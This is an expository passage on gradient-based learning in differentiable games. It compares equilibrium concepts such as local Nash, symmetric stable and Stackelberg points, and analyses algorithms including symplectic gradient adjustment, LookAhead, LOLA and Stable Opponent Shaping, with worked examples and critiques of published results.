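Player i chooses a rule uᵢ = −Kᵢz, where Kᵢ contains two numbers, so the game has four parameters in all. Player i's cost is quadratic in z and uᵢ, summed over time. The researchers varied two weights in player 2's cost, q on the second component of the state and r on the player's own control. For each setting, they sampled 1,000 matrices A with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, computed a global Nash equilibrium for each game, and checked the eigenvalues of J there. They ran the whole experiment ten times.

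In the worst settings, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in about 25% of the games. The paper gives the lower end of the range as 0% in one sentence and as at least 5% in the next. A companion paper, *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019), may explain the discrepancy. Its experiments also varied b, the first entry of B₂, between −0.5 and 0.5, and found no such games. With b = 0, they found at least 5% for every q and r tried. The first paper keeps b at 0, so 5% is the figure that fits its experiment.

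The result for varying b is puzzling because the range includes b = 0, where the proportion is 5%. A strict saddle persists under any small enough change to the game, so the proportion should not drop to zero as soon as b moves away from 0.

These percentages depend on the distribution of A and the cost matrices, which the researchers chose, and changing r alone can raise the proportion to 25%. The experiment shows that strict-saddle equilibria are easy to find and don't require an exact coincidence between the parameters. It doesn't show how often they occur in games that people need to solve, and it gives little support to the paper's suggestion that they are "likely to be very common" with more complicated costs. By contrast, *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that noisy gradient play converged reliably to equilibria in simulations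 of companies that store and resell electricity. One of its two models of electricity prices gives a potential game, but the other in general does not.

The cost in a linear-quadratic game is infinite if the players fail to stabilise the state, so the theorem with a global bound on J does not apply. In 2019 Mazumdar and colleagues proved a local version for starting points near the equilibrium. They also proved that, under mild conditions, every fixed point of these games is a global Nash equilibrium. So if a game has only one equilibrium and it is a strict saddle, gradient play has no other point to converge to. In two such games, the players ended up in cycles.

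Strict-saddle equilibria also affect how economists measure the harm from selfish behaviour. In a congestion game, players choose resources, such as roads, whose cost rises as more players use them. The price of anarchy is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If each resource's cost is a linear function of its number of users, with no negative coefficients, this ratio is at most 5/2. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved that the equilibria used to show that such bounds are tight are strict saddles of the potential, which natural learning dynamics reach only from a measure-zero set of starting points. In some textbook examples, these equilibria are even maxima of the potential. The price of anarchy may therefore measure a worst case that learning players almost never reach.

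### Special starts, other limits and slow escapes

The theorem assumes a random starting point, but people often choose one that isn't random. If the players in the opening example are two copies of the same program and start with the same parameter value, x and y stay equal and play converges to the saddle.

Gradient descent can avoid strict saddles and still fail to converge. It may diverge, as in the opening example, cycle, or repeatedly return close to a saddle without converging to it. If it does converge, the limit need not be attracting, although Mazumdar and colleagues say it must be. For instance, gradient descent on the single loss x³ with a small step size converges to 0 from every small positive start, although 0 is neither a strict saddle nor a minimum.

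The theorem also gives no limit on how long an escape takes. In the opening example, suppose the players start at (1, 0.998) with α = 0.1. Their distance from the origin falls from 1.41 to 0.008 in the first 17 steps, which looks like convergence. Then it grows, and it passes 1 at step 69. When λ is real and negative, a displacement δ along its eigenvector grows to size R in about

ln(R/δ) / ln(1 + α|λ|)

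steps, as long as the linearisation holds. Starting a thousand times closer to the line x = y therefore delays the escape by only about 72 steps.

Escape is much slower when λ is close to zero. In the two linear-quadratic games that ended in cycles, the step size was 0.05. The most negative eigenvalue in one game was −0.21, so a displacement takes about 660 steps to grow a thousandfold. In the other, the repelling pair was −0.01 ± 0.08i, and the same growth takes about 14,000 steps. The published eigenvalues are rounded to two decimal places, so the true number could be anywhere from 9,000 to 27,000. A run of a few thousand steps in that game could easily end near the equilibrium and appear to have found it.

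For single losses, the delay can be far worse. Musat and Boumal cite work showing that gradient descent can need exponentially many steps when started in some regions of positive measure. Methods that add noise of equal strength in all directions reach an approximate local minimum in polynomial time with high probability.

In *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos (2026) proved that finding an approximate fixed point that is not a strict saddle is PLS-hard under constraints. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PLS, a class of local-search problems for which no general polynomial-time algorithm is known. The result holds even for two parameters confined to a square, with every approximate fixed point well away from the edges. It is also hard to find certain approximate local Nash equilibria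 when two players share a loss and each controls one number between 0 and 1. These results allow the required accuracy to be exponentially fine. For coarser accuracies, some algorithms run in time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

Kontogiannis and colleagues also show that, unless two widely used complexity classes coincide, no efficiently computable and continuous update rule can exclude strict saddles from its approximate fixed points for every loss. The loss (x² − 1)², which has a maximum at 0 and minima at −1 and 1, shows part of the difficulty. A rule that always moves downhill must go left from points just below 0 and right from points just above it, so if the rule is continuous, it must stay still at 0. Gradient descent also stays still at 0, and it avoids the maximum only because almost no starting points lead there.

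## Deciding which kind of point to look for

Every symmetric stable point is also a local Nash equilibrium, except possibly where S has a zero eigenvalue. Choosing between the two concepts therefore mostly means deciding whether a local Nash equilibrium is enough or whether S should also be positive definite there. Whether the point needs to be a Nash equilibrium at all is a separate question, since gradient play can converge to points that are not.

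### The case for symmetric stable points

Letcher and colleagues argue for symmetric stability partly by analogy with minimising a single loss, where the symmetric stable points are exactly the minima that gradient descent provably reaches. With several players, symmetric stability no longer guarantees convergence. Gradient play moves away from the symmetric stable origin of the game with losses xy and −xy, but converges to the origin when J = [[1, 4], [0, 1]], which is not symmetric stable. If the aim is to preserve convergence, the natural generalisation of a minimum is a point that attracts gradient play.

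Their other argument uses the game in which both players have the loss xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, although the players can lower both losses without limit by moving together. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher and colleagues add that any algorithm that converges to Nash equilibria will converge to this undesirable saddle. This need not hold for an algorithm that converges to only some Nash equilibria, and gradient play almost surely avoids this one. The example shows that a Nash equilibrium is not always worth finding, but leaves open whether a point must be a Nash equilibrium to be worth finding. It also supports attraction as a criterion as much as symmetric stability, because the origin is a strict saddle and both criteria exclude it.

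### Would a player who leaves be punished?

The two concepts conflict most directly in the game with losses x³ + xy and −xy. The origin is symmetric stable but not a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 can lower its loss by making x slightly negative. Letcher and colleagues defend the origin by arguing that player 1 "would later be punished for doing so", because the terms xy and −xy dominate nearby and the origin is the only solution of the game with those terms alone.

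Player 1 does lose at first if player 2 responds and x stays where it is. But suppose that both players keep following their gradients. In the limit of very small steps, play satisfies

dx/dt = −3x² − y, dy/dt = x,

and the quantity (x² + y/3 − 1/18)e^(6y) stays constant. Near the origin, the curves on which it is constant are closed loops, so the players circle the origin without approaching it. Each loop is symmetric about the y-axis, and play spends as much time near (x, y) as near (−x, y). Player 1's loss has opposite signs at those two points, so it averages exactly zero over a full circuit. That is the same as player 1's loss at the origin, so the gains cancel the punishment.

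With finite steps, player 1 eventually does much better than that. The players spiral outwards until 3x² + y exceeds 1/6, after which x keeps falling and both losses decrease without limit. For example, if the players start at (−0.1, 0) with α = 0.5, they reach about (−4.6, −1.5) after 17 steps, where player 1's loss is about −93 and player 2's is about −6.8. Smaller steps only delay this. The claim about punishment is therefore wrong for gradient play, though it might be true for some other way of responding.

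This dispute matters little in practice, because a slight change to player 1's loss can make the two concepts agree about the origin.

### The case for local Nash equilibria

If a point is not a local Nash equilibrium, some player can lower their own loss by slightly changing only their own parameters, and a self-interested player needs a reason not to. The definition assumes nothing about how the players learn. Unlike symmetric stability, it also doesn't depend on the units in which each player's loss is measured.

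Mazumdar and colleagues therefore regard attracting points that are not Nash equilibria as "artifacts of the players' algorithms". At such a point, at least one player would deviate if they were not using gradient descent. The origin of the zero-sum game with J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]] fits this description, since it stops attracting play if player 2 learns fast enough. Player 2 could also abandon small gradient steps and jump away from the origin, but whether the jump benefits player 2 depends on how soon player 1 reacts.

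A designer who controls both players may not care whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues point out that the players may be components of one system, such as the two networks in a generative adversarial network. The generator changes only through training, and a step that would benefit one network alone does no harm if training never takes it. In line with this view, the update rule they propose in their work on game mechanics does not have to serve each player's self-interest.

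This reply removes a requirement without supplying another, so the designer still has to decide what makes one outcome better than another. The losses may not help much with this. Letcher and colleagues say that the losses of the two networks in a generative adversarial network are not useful guides to the quality of its images. If the losses do measure what the designer wants, the designer can minimise a weighted sum of them by ordinary gradient descent, and there is no longer a game to solve. In a zero-sum game, however, the unweighted sum is always zero, so minimising it achieves nothing.

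### Neither concept ranks outcomes by loss

Consider the losses

ℓ₁ = x²/2 − y and ℓ₂ = y²/2 − x.

The simultaneous gradient is (x, y) and J is the identity matrix. The origin is strictly symmetric stable, attracting and a differential Nash equilibrium, and each player's loss there is 0. Both players have a lower loss, −½, at (1, 1), but gradient descent moves each player back towards the origin because the terms −y and −x contribute nothing to the gradient of the player whose loss contains them.

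This case is common. At a fixed point of any two-player game, let g₁ be the gradient of player 1's loss with respect to player 2's parameters, and g₂ the gradient of player 2's loss with respect to player 1's. If player 1 moves a small distance along −g₂ and player 2 along −g₁, player 1's loss falls in proportion to ‖g₁‖² and player 2's in proportion to ‖g₂‖². So whenever both gradients are nonzero, the players can both reduce their losses by moving together. The objection to the origin of the shared loss xy therefore applies to many symmetric stable points too. Zero-sum games and games with a shared loss are exceptions, because g₁ and g₂ are zero at every fixed point of those games.

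Letcher and colleagues' experiment on the iterated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for a player whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The game continues forever, and each round counts 0.96 times as much as the one before. Each player has five parameters, which set the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

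If both players always defect, they are at a Nash equilibrium where each has a normalised loss of 2. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, they are at another equilibrium, where each has a loss of 1.

The researchers trained the players 300 times with each method, using a step size of 1 and random starting parameters centred on a one-half chance of cooperation. Gradient play, LookAhead, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment mostly ended in defection, with losses near 2, although the last three are intended to improve convergence to stable points. Two opponent-shaping methods, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), mostly ended in tit-for-tat, with losses near 1. In these methods, each player accounts for how their parameters affect the other's next learning step.

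The experiment shows that two methods can have the same local guarantee and still lead to very different losses. It does not show that stable points are always poor targets, since SOS itself provably converges to symmetric stable points from nearby. The researchers chose one of SOS's settings to avoid poor stable points, so they recognised that some are worse than others. The experiment is weaker evidence about the classification itself, because always defecting and tit-for-tat both use probabilities of 0 or 1, which lie on the boundary of the possible values, where the tests on J do not directly apply.

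### When one player moves first

The Nash test holds the other players still, which is the wrong comparison if one player commits to a choice and another then responds. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. For zero-sum games, Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, study a local version that Jin and colleagues proposed in 2020. Suppose player 1 leads and wants to minimise f(x, y), while player 2 wants to maximise it. The point (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if

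- y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y), and
- for every small enough ε > 0, x* is a local minimum of the highest value of f(x, y) that player 2 can reach within a distance ε of y*.

The leader is thus preparing for the worst response, but only among nearby responses. When player 2's own-curvature block is invertible, there is a simpler test. That block must be positive definite in J, and x* must be a local minimum of f(x, y(x)), where y(x) is player 2's local best response to x. If J₁₁, J₁₂, J₂₁ and J₂₂ are the blocks of J, the second condition holds if

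J₁₁ − J₁₂J₂₂⁻¹J₂₁

is positive definite, and fails if this matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Multiplying either player's loss by a positive constant does not affect the result.

Now take J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]] again. If player 1 leads, the origin fails because the follower's own curvature is −1. If player 2 leads, the follower's own curvature is 3, and the leader's curvature after allowing for the response is

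−1 − (−2)(2)/3 = 1/3.

Both numbers are positive, so the origin qualifies. Player 2 would gain by moving away only if player 1 did not respond, and a leader knows that player 1 will. So the origin is not just an artefact if player 2 really does lead. This also helps explain why the origin attracts play as long as player 1 learns more than a third as fast as player 2, since a player who learns quickly behaves like a follower.

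In zero-sum games, a point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it qualifies whichever player leads. Some games have no such point, and the order of play then changes the outcome. Zhang and colleagues give the example

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy.

If player 1 leads, the only safe choice is x = 0, which gives f = 0, because player 2 can make f arbitrarily large for any other x. If player 2 leads, the best choice is y = 0, and player 1 responds with x = 1 or x = −1, which gives f = −¼, so each player would rather follow. Zhang and colleagues note that the original formulation of generative adversarial networks makes the generator the leader, because that formulation finds the best discriminator for each generator and then chooses the generator.

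In games that are not zero-sum, a local Stackelberg point is one where the follower is at a local minimum of their own loss and the leader is at a local minimum after allowing for the follower's response. Such a point need not be a fixed point. The derivative of the leader's loss is

∂ℓ₁/∂x + (∂ℓ₁/∂y) y′(x),

and the second term vanishes in a zero-sum game, because the follower's gradient is zero and ℓ₁ = −ℓ₂. In other games it may not. With losses x²/2 − y and y²/2 − xy, the follower chooses y = x, so the leader minimises x²/2 − x and chooses x = 1. Both losses at (1, 1) are −½. The only fixed point is the origin, where both are 0. Gradient play converges to the origin because player 1 ignores the effect of x on y. To benefit from leading, player 1 must be able to commit to x = 1, since once y = 1, player 1 would prefer to reduce x.

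### Static stability

Economics offers a justification for testing S that does not depend on any learning algorithm. In *Static Stability in Games*, Milchtaich (2020) considers players who switch one at a time from one set of strategies to another nearby. Each switch changes the mover's payoff. The original strategies are statically stable if the sum of these changes, averaged over all the orders in which the players could move, is negative for every nearby alternative. The players then have an overall incentive not to switch.

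To compare this condition with S, replace payoffs by losses and use the quadratic family with J = [[a, b], [c, d]]. Suppose the players move from the origin to (x, y). If player 1 moves first, the movers' losses rise by a total of

ax²/2 + dy²/2 + cxy.

If player 2 moves first, the last term is bxy instead. The average is

ax²/2 + dy²/2 + (b + c)xy/2 = ½zᵀSz, where z = (x, y).

In this family, the origin is therefore statically stable exactly when S is positive definite. Milchtaich's matrix H contains second derivatives of payoffs, so H = −J, and his condition that H be negative definite is the same as S being positive definite. He proves that this condition is sufficient for static stability at an equilibrium of a general game. A weaker version of static stability also allows the average change in payoff to be zero. Even this version requires S to be positive semidefinite at an equilibrium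 in the interior of the strategy spaces.

The two concepts differ when S has a zero eigenvalue. For the game with losses x³ + xy and −xy, the average rise in the movers' losses is x³, which is negative for x < 0, so the origin fails even the weaker version although it is symmetric stable. Milchtaich (2017) points out in *Static Stability in Games Part II* that every statically stable point is a strict local equilibrium, because the alternatives it is compared with include those in which only one player moves.

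The earlier paper also gives two games that show how little static stability implies about some kinds of learning. In terms of losses, the first game has J = [[2, −3], [1, 1]] and the second has J = [[2, −3], [0, 1]]. The origin is a strict Nash equilibrium of both and attracts gradient play in both, but it is statically stable only in the first. In the second, moving to (2, 3) lowers the movers' losses by an average of ½. Yet players who take turns choosing their best responses move ever farther from the origin in the first game and soon reach it in the second.

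Adding one player's gain to another's loss makes sense only if the two are comparable. Milchtaich acknowledges that assuming this goes against the usual view in economics, and suggests that money may provide a common scale. This assumption is also why symmetric stability depends on the units of the losses, which is reasonable if all the losses are in dollars, but not if someone chose the scale of each neural network's loss for convenience. A point can also be statically stable even when another point gives every player a lower loss. In the game with losses x²/2 − y and y²/2 − x, the origin is statically stable, but both players have lower losses at (1, 1).

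### Matching the concept to the purpose

Suppose one designer controls all the players. If the losses measure what the designer wants, the simplest approach is to minimise a weighted sum of them. If the losses are only a means of training, the designer should look for attracting points, which need not be Nash equilibria, and judge them by an outside measure such as image quality. If the learning rates may change during training, it also helps to require S to be positive definite, or to use Rosen's weighted condition if the losses have different units. Points that meet either condition remain attracting at every ratio of learning rates.

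Self-interested players who choose independently need a local Nash equilibrium, preferably a differential one, which is easier to verify. If they learn by gradient play, the equilibrium should also be attracting at their learning rates. When there are several such equilibria, the way to choose between them is to compare the losses directly. If the players can make binding agreements, they should also check whether g₁ and g₂ are both nonzero, because if so they can do better than the equilibrium. Static stability is a useful extra requirement when the losses are in money and players sometimes make moves that cost them a little.

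If one player commits first and the other responds, the right concept is a local minimax point in a zero-sum game and a local Stackelberg point in other games. The analyst has to specify who leads, because the answer can depend on it. If the order in a zero-sum game is unknown, a local Nash equilibrium is the safer target because it is a local minimax point whichever player leads.

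## Choosing an algorithm that reaches the chosen kind of point

Most algorithms for differentiable games multiply the simultaneous gradient ξ(w) by a matrix X(w) before taking a step, so the update is w ← w − αX(w)ξ(w). Every fixed point of the game is also a fixed point of the algorithm, and if X is always invertible, there are no others. At a small displacement z from a fixed point, Xξ is approximately XJz, because ξ is zero at the fixed point and so the change in X has no first-order effect. The convergence test from Ostrowski's theorem therefore uses the eigenvalues of XJ instead of those of J. If all the eigenvalues of XJ have positive real parts, the algorithm converges from nearby for small enough α. The task is to find an X for which the wanted points pass this test and the unwanted ones fail it.

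### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Gradient play already descends a single function in a potential game. In a Hamiltonian game, players can reach a fixed point by descending ½‖ξ‖² instead, whose gradient Jᵀξ equals Aᵀξ when S is zero. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher and colleagues combine the two directions into the symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), which replaces ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ,

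where the number λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Here X = I + λAᵀ. The adjustment vanishes in potential games. It is also always perpendicular to ξ, because ξᵀAᵀξ = 0, so it can never cancel ξ and create a new fixed point. Since Aᵀξ = ½(Jᵀξ − Jξ), a program can compute it with two Jacobian-vector products, each of which costs about as much as another gradient, and never has to store J.

Let κ be the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S at a symmetric stable point. Letcher and colleagues prove that SGA converges to the point when started nearby if 0 < λ < 4/κ and α is small enough. If κ = 0, any positive λ works.

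The proof studies J(I + λAᵀ), which has the same eigenvalues as (I + λAᵀ)J. For any vector u,

uᵀJ(I + λAᵀ)u = uᵀSu + λuᵀSAᵀu + λ‖Aᵀu‖².

Only the middle term can be negative. Subtracting σI from S, where σ is its smallest eigenvalue, does not change that term, because uᵀAᵀu = 0. Let s² = uᵀ(S − σI)u and t = ‖Aᵀu‖. The middle term is then at least −λ√κ·st, so the whole expression is at least

s² − λ√κ·st + λt².

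If λ < 4/κ, this is positive unless s and t are both zero. In that case Au = 0 and Su = σu, so the original expression is σ‖u‖², which is positive because σ cannot be zero when J is invertible. So all the eigenvalues of (I + λAᵀ)J have positive real parts.

The bound on λ is sufficient but not always necessary. With two players who have one parameter each, (I + λAᵀ)J has trace a + d + 2λq² and determinant (1 + λ²q²) det J, where q = (b − c)/2. At a symmetric stable point, both are positive for every positive λ.

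SGA therefore reaches the origin of the game with losses xy and −xy, which gradient play never does. It also helps where gradient play converges slowly. For J = [[1, 10], [−10, 1]], the eigenvalues of (I + λAᵀ)J are

(1 + 100λ) ± 10(1 − λ)i.

With λ = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 11 ± 9i, and the bound on α rises from 0.0198 to about 0.109, close to the largest bound any λ gives. With λ = 1, both eigenvalues are 101, and the bound falls back to 0.0198. The table shows the factor by which each step multiplies the distance from the origin.

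| step size | gradient play | SGA, λ = 0.1 | SGA, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.895 | 0.01 |
| 0.032 | 1.020 | 0.709 | 2.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.345 | 0.906 | 9.1 |

With λ = 1 and α = 1/101, SGA would reach the origin in a single step, but it diverges if the step size is three times as large. With a smaller λ, SGA is slower at its best step size but converges over a much wider range of step sizes. In Letcher and colleagues' runs on this game, SGA converges at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.032 and overshoots at 0.1. Plain SGA steps with λ = 1, the default in their published algorithm, could not have converged at 0.032.

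### Choosing the sign of λ

A positive λ can also pull players towards a point they should leave. In the earlier game with losses −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy, where ε is small and positive, the origin is symmetric unstable, but the eigenvalues of (I + λAᵀ)J are

(λ − ε) ± (1 + λε)i,

so SGA converges to it whenever λ > ε and α is small enough. The repulsion is weak and the rotation strong, and the adjustment turns rotation into attraction.

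To avoid this, Letcher and colleagues test the sign of ξᵀSξ, which a program can compute as ξᵀJξ. A small gradient step lowers ½‖ξ‖² when this number is positive and raises it when the number is negative. The number is positive near a fixed point where S is positive definite, and negative near a symmetric unstable point. A second number, (Aᵀξ)ᵀ(Jᵀξ), is positive when the adjustment points up the slope of ½‖ξ‖² and negative when it points down. Giving λ the sign of the product of the two numbers bends the players' path towards a fixed point of the first kind and away from one of the second. Where S has eigenvalues of both signs, the sign of ξᵀSξ depends on the players' position, so a positive value at one position does not establish that S is positive semidefinite.

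The published algorithm weakens this safeguard. It divides the product by the number of parameters and adds 0.1 before taking the sign, to favour stable points slightly. But the product shrinks like ‖ξ‖⁴ near any fixed point, so at points near enough to it, the added 0.1 keeps the sum positive and λ is always 1. In the example with ε = 0.1, λ is 1 everywhere within about 1.18 of the origin. For any step size below 0.89, players who start there converge to the unstable point that the test was meant to exclude.

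### Consensus optimisation

Consensus optimisation, which Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger proposed in 2017, adds the whole gradient of ½‖ξ‖², so its direction is ξ + λJᵀξ. The matrix to check is J + λJᵀJ. Since

uᵀ(J + λJᵀJ)u = uᵀSu + λ‖Ju‖²,

every symmetric stable point attracts the algorithm for every positive λ, with no upper limit like 4/κ.

However, the second term is positive at every fixed point with an invertible Jacobian, whatever its kind, and it outweighs the first when λ is large enough. Letcher and colleagues give the example of two players who share the loss −(c/2)(x² + y²), with c positive. The adjusted direction is c(λc − 1)(x, y), so if λ > 1/c, small steps take the players to the origin, where their loss is at its global maximum, whereas plain gradient descent moves them away from it. When both players have the loss xy, consensus optimisation also converges to the saddle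 at the origin if λ > 1.

Letcher and colleagues repair the first failure by giving the extra term the sign of ξᵀSξ, but the repaired version can still worsen the conditioning of potential games. For example, if the potential has curvatures of 1 and 100, then with λ = 1 the adjusted curvatures are 2 and 10,100. The ratio between them rises from 100 to 5,050, so descent becomes much slower in the flatter direction.

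### Does SGA avoid strict saddles?

SGA avoids a strict saddle from almost every nearby start if λ is small enough for that saddle. The eigenvalues of (I + λAᵀ)J vary continuously with λ and equal those of J at λ = 0, so at least one still has a negative real part when λ is close enough to zero. For small α the update is also invertible near the saddle, so the stable manifold argument used for gradient play shows that the nearby starts from which SGA converges to the saddle have measure zero. The losses need three continuous derivatives because the update already contains second derivatives.

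Letcher and colleagues state this theorem, but in their proof they write the update as w − α(I − αJ)ξ, which contains neither λ nor A. To first order in α, this is the update of a different algorithm, optimistic gradient descent.

No single positive λ keeps SGA from converging to saddles in every game, because how small λ must be depends on the saddle. For example, a zero-sum game can have a saddle with J = [[1, 2], [−2, −2]]. The eigenvalues of J are about −0.5 ± 1.32i, so gradient play moves away from the saddle. The adjusted matrix has trace −1 + 8λ and a positive determinant, so SGA converges to the saddle for any λ above 1/8.

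### Cheaper ways to remove rotation

Optimistic gradient descent uses the update w ← w − α(2ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁), where ξₜ and ξₜ₋₁ are the current and previous simultaneous gradients. The difference ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁ is roughly −αJξ, so the method uses second-order information without computing second derivatives.

Letcher and colleagues compare it with SGA on a Hamiltonian game between four players with one parameter each, where J has the eigenvalues ±2.41i and ±0.41i. SGA with λ = 1 converges for α below 0.29 and optimistic gradient descent for α below 0.24, close to the limit of 0.22 they observed. At α = 0.2, SGA eventually needs about 74 steps to reduce the distance tenfold, and optimistic gradient descent about 660. Even if each SGA step costs as much as three gradients, SGA is the cheaper method here. (In their two-player comparison, with losses w₁ᵀw₂ and −w₁ᵀw₂, they report that optimistic gradient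 descent converges for step sizes between 0.3 and 1.2. With those losses it diverges above 1/√3, or about 0.58. The reported range would fit losses half as large.)

Vater and colleagues keep the SGA formula but estimate A from past gradients. After a step Δw that changes a player's gradient by Δg, they update their estimate M of that player's rows of J to

M + (Δg − MΔw)Δwᵀ / ‖Δw‖².

This correction is the smallest change that makes the estimate agree with the latest step. The off-diagonal blocks then provide the estimate of A. The method is called low-rank because each correction has rank one, but the estimates are full matrices. With d parameters in total, each step takes on the order of d² operations, and the estimates require storing d² numbers, which is a trillion for a million parameters.

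In an experiment on a small neural network, the low-rank method reached losses comparable to those of SGA in less computing time. But the comparison used a version of SGA that assembled the mixed second derivatives explicitly, which Letcher and colleagues' implementation avoids. For large networks, two Jacobian-vector products should require much less computation than working with a d × d matrix. The low-rank method is more attractive for moderate d, when gradients are available but second derivatives are not.

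### LookAhead

Another group of algorithms starts from what each player expects the others to do. In LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser introduced in 2010 without naming it, each player assumes that the others are about to take a gradient step and computes their own gradient at the parameters the others would then have. To first order, the players follow

(I − αJₒ)ξ,

where Jₒ is J with the own-curvature blocks replaced by zeros. In the opponent-shaping paper, Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges from nearby to every symmetric stable point, and avoids strict saddles, if α is small enough.

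The theorem is correct, but the convergence proof relies on a false lemma. According to the lemma, if a continuous function g(α, u) is positive for all small enough positive α at each u in a compact set, then there is a single range of small positive α on which g is positive for every u. The function |α − u|, for u between 0 and 1, is a counterexample, since it is zero at u = α however small α is.

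A direct calculation avoids the lemma. Eigenvalues of J with positive real parts keep them when α is small, so only an imaginary eigenvalue iω could cause trouble. Let v be its eigenvector, with length 1. At a symmetric stable point Sv = 0, so v* is also a left eigenvector of J. Replacing J with (I − αJₒ)J therefore moves the eigenvalue by approximately

−αv*JₒJv = −iαω(iω − v*Dv) = αω² + iαω(v*Dv),

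where D = J − Jₒ contains the own-curvature blocks. D is symmetric, so v*Dv is real, and the eigenvalue gains the positive real part αω². If several eigenvectors share the eigenvalue iω, the same calculation on the space they span gives the same result.

In a two-player zero-sum game Jₒ equals A, so LookAhead is SGA with λ = α. It can be slow because a small step size α also makes the adjustment small. In the game with losses xy and −xy, with α = 0.1, LookAhead takes about 460 steps to reduce the distance from the origin tenfold, while SGA with λ = 1 takes 24.

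### LOLA and the tandem game

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes one step further. Each player also considers how their own parameters will affect the step that the others take. Player 1 therefore lowers

ℓ₁(w₁, w₂ − α∇₂ℓ₂(w₁, w₂))

and differentiates through the predicted step. To first order, player 1's direction is

∇₁ℓ₁ − α∇₁₂ℓ₁∇₂ℓ₂ − α(∇₂₁ℓ₂)ᵀ∇₂ℓ₁.

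The first two terms are LookAhead. The third is the shaping term, which adjusts player 1's update to steer player 2's learning in player 1's favor. It led players to tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but it may not be zero at a fixed point, because ∇₂ℓ₁ can be nonzero there even though ∇₂ℓ₂ is zero. LOLA therefore does not have the form Xξ, and it can push players away from a fixed point even if they start exactly on it. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games or games with a shared loss, where ∇₂ℓ₁ is also zero at every fixed point.

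Letcher and colleagues illustrate the failure with two cyclists who sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and push on their pedals with forces x and y. Their losses are

ℓ₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and ℓ₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

The bicycle moves coherently if the forces cancel, but each cyclist finds it easier to pedal forwards. The simultaneous gradient is 2(x + y − 1)(1, 1), so every point on the line x + y = 1 is a fixed point. LOLA's direction is instead

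2[(1 − 4α)(x + y) − (1 − 2α)](1, 1),

which is zero where x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). When α < ¼, LOLA converges to this second line, on which x + y is greater than 1. When α is ¼ or more, it does not converge, so the claim in the paper that x + y exceeds 1 for every positive α is false but harmless.

The players' extra loss under LOLA is easy to calculate because neither LOLA nor gradient play changes x − y. With α = 0.1, LOLA ends at x + y = 4/3, and each player's loss is 4/9 higher than if both had used gradient play from the same start. The loss is higher because each player pushes harder, expecting the other to yield, and neither does. The calculation agrees with the average loss over Letcher and colleagues' 300 runs.

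The convergence theorems for symmetric stable points do not cover the tandem game, because its Jacobian, [[2, 2], [2, 2]], is singular. LOLA also fails when the Jacobian is nonsingular. Adding εx²/2 to the first loss and εy²/2 to the second, with ε positive, gives a game with one fixed point, which is strictly symmetric stable. LOLA still moves away from this point because its shaping term is not zero there.

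### Stable Opponent Shaping

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) is Letcher and colleagues' compromise between LookAhead and LOLA. It multiplies LOLA's shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1, so p = 0 gives LookAhead and p = 1 gives LOLA. At every step, SOS sets p to the smaller of two limits.

The first limit keeps the update from opposing LookAhead. If the shaping term points against LookAhead's direction ξ₀, the players reduce p as needed to keep the inner product of the combined direction with ξ₀ at least (1 − a)‖ξ₀‖², where a is a constant between 0 and 1. The combined direction can therefore be zero only where ξ₀ is zero, so if α is small and SOS converges, it converges to a fixed point of the game.

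The second limit sets p to ‖ξ‖² once ‖ξ‖ falls below a threshold b, also between 0 and 1. Near a fixed point, the shaping term then shrinks with the square of the distance, which is too fast to affect the linearisation. For losses with three continuous derivatives, SOS therefore keeps LookAhead's convergence to symmetric stable points and its avoidance of strict saddles. It also shares LookAhead's slow final convergence, because shaping affects which fixed point the players approach but does not help them converge once they are near it.

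In the tandem game, SOS reached the original line of fixed points, with an average loss of 0. SOS requires more information than SGA, because its shaping term contains the gradient of each player's loss with respect to the other players' parameters.

### Reaching only Nash equilibria in zero-sum games

None of these methods excludes attracting points that are not Nash equilibria. In the earlier zero-sum game with J = [[3, 2], [−2, −1]], player 2 is at a maximum of their own loss at the origin. SGA changes the trace from 2 to 2 + 8λ and the determinant from 1 to 1 + 4λ². Consensus optimisation changes them to 2 + 18λ and (1 + λ)². The trace and determinant are positive for every positive λ, so both methods still converge to the origin.

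Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, trace the problem to the antisymmetric part A, because it stabilises points that S alone would make repelling. Their method, local symplectic surgery, removes A from the linearisation. Where J is invertible, its idealised direction is

½(ξ + JᵀJ⁻¹ξ).

Near a fixed point, ξ ≈ Jz, so this is approximately ½(J + Jᵀ)z = Sz. In a two-player zero-sum game, S contains only the blocks for each player's own curvature, so a fixed point attracts the linearised dynamics exactly when it is a differential Nash equilibrium. In the example, S has diagonal entries 3 and −1, and player 2 moves away from the origin exponentially. The eigenvalues of S are also real, so play no longer circles the fixed point. For J = [[1, 10], [−10, 1]], the step-size bound for the idealised method is 2, the same as without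 interaction between the players.

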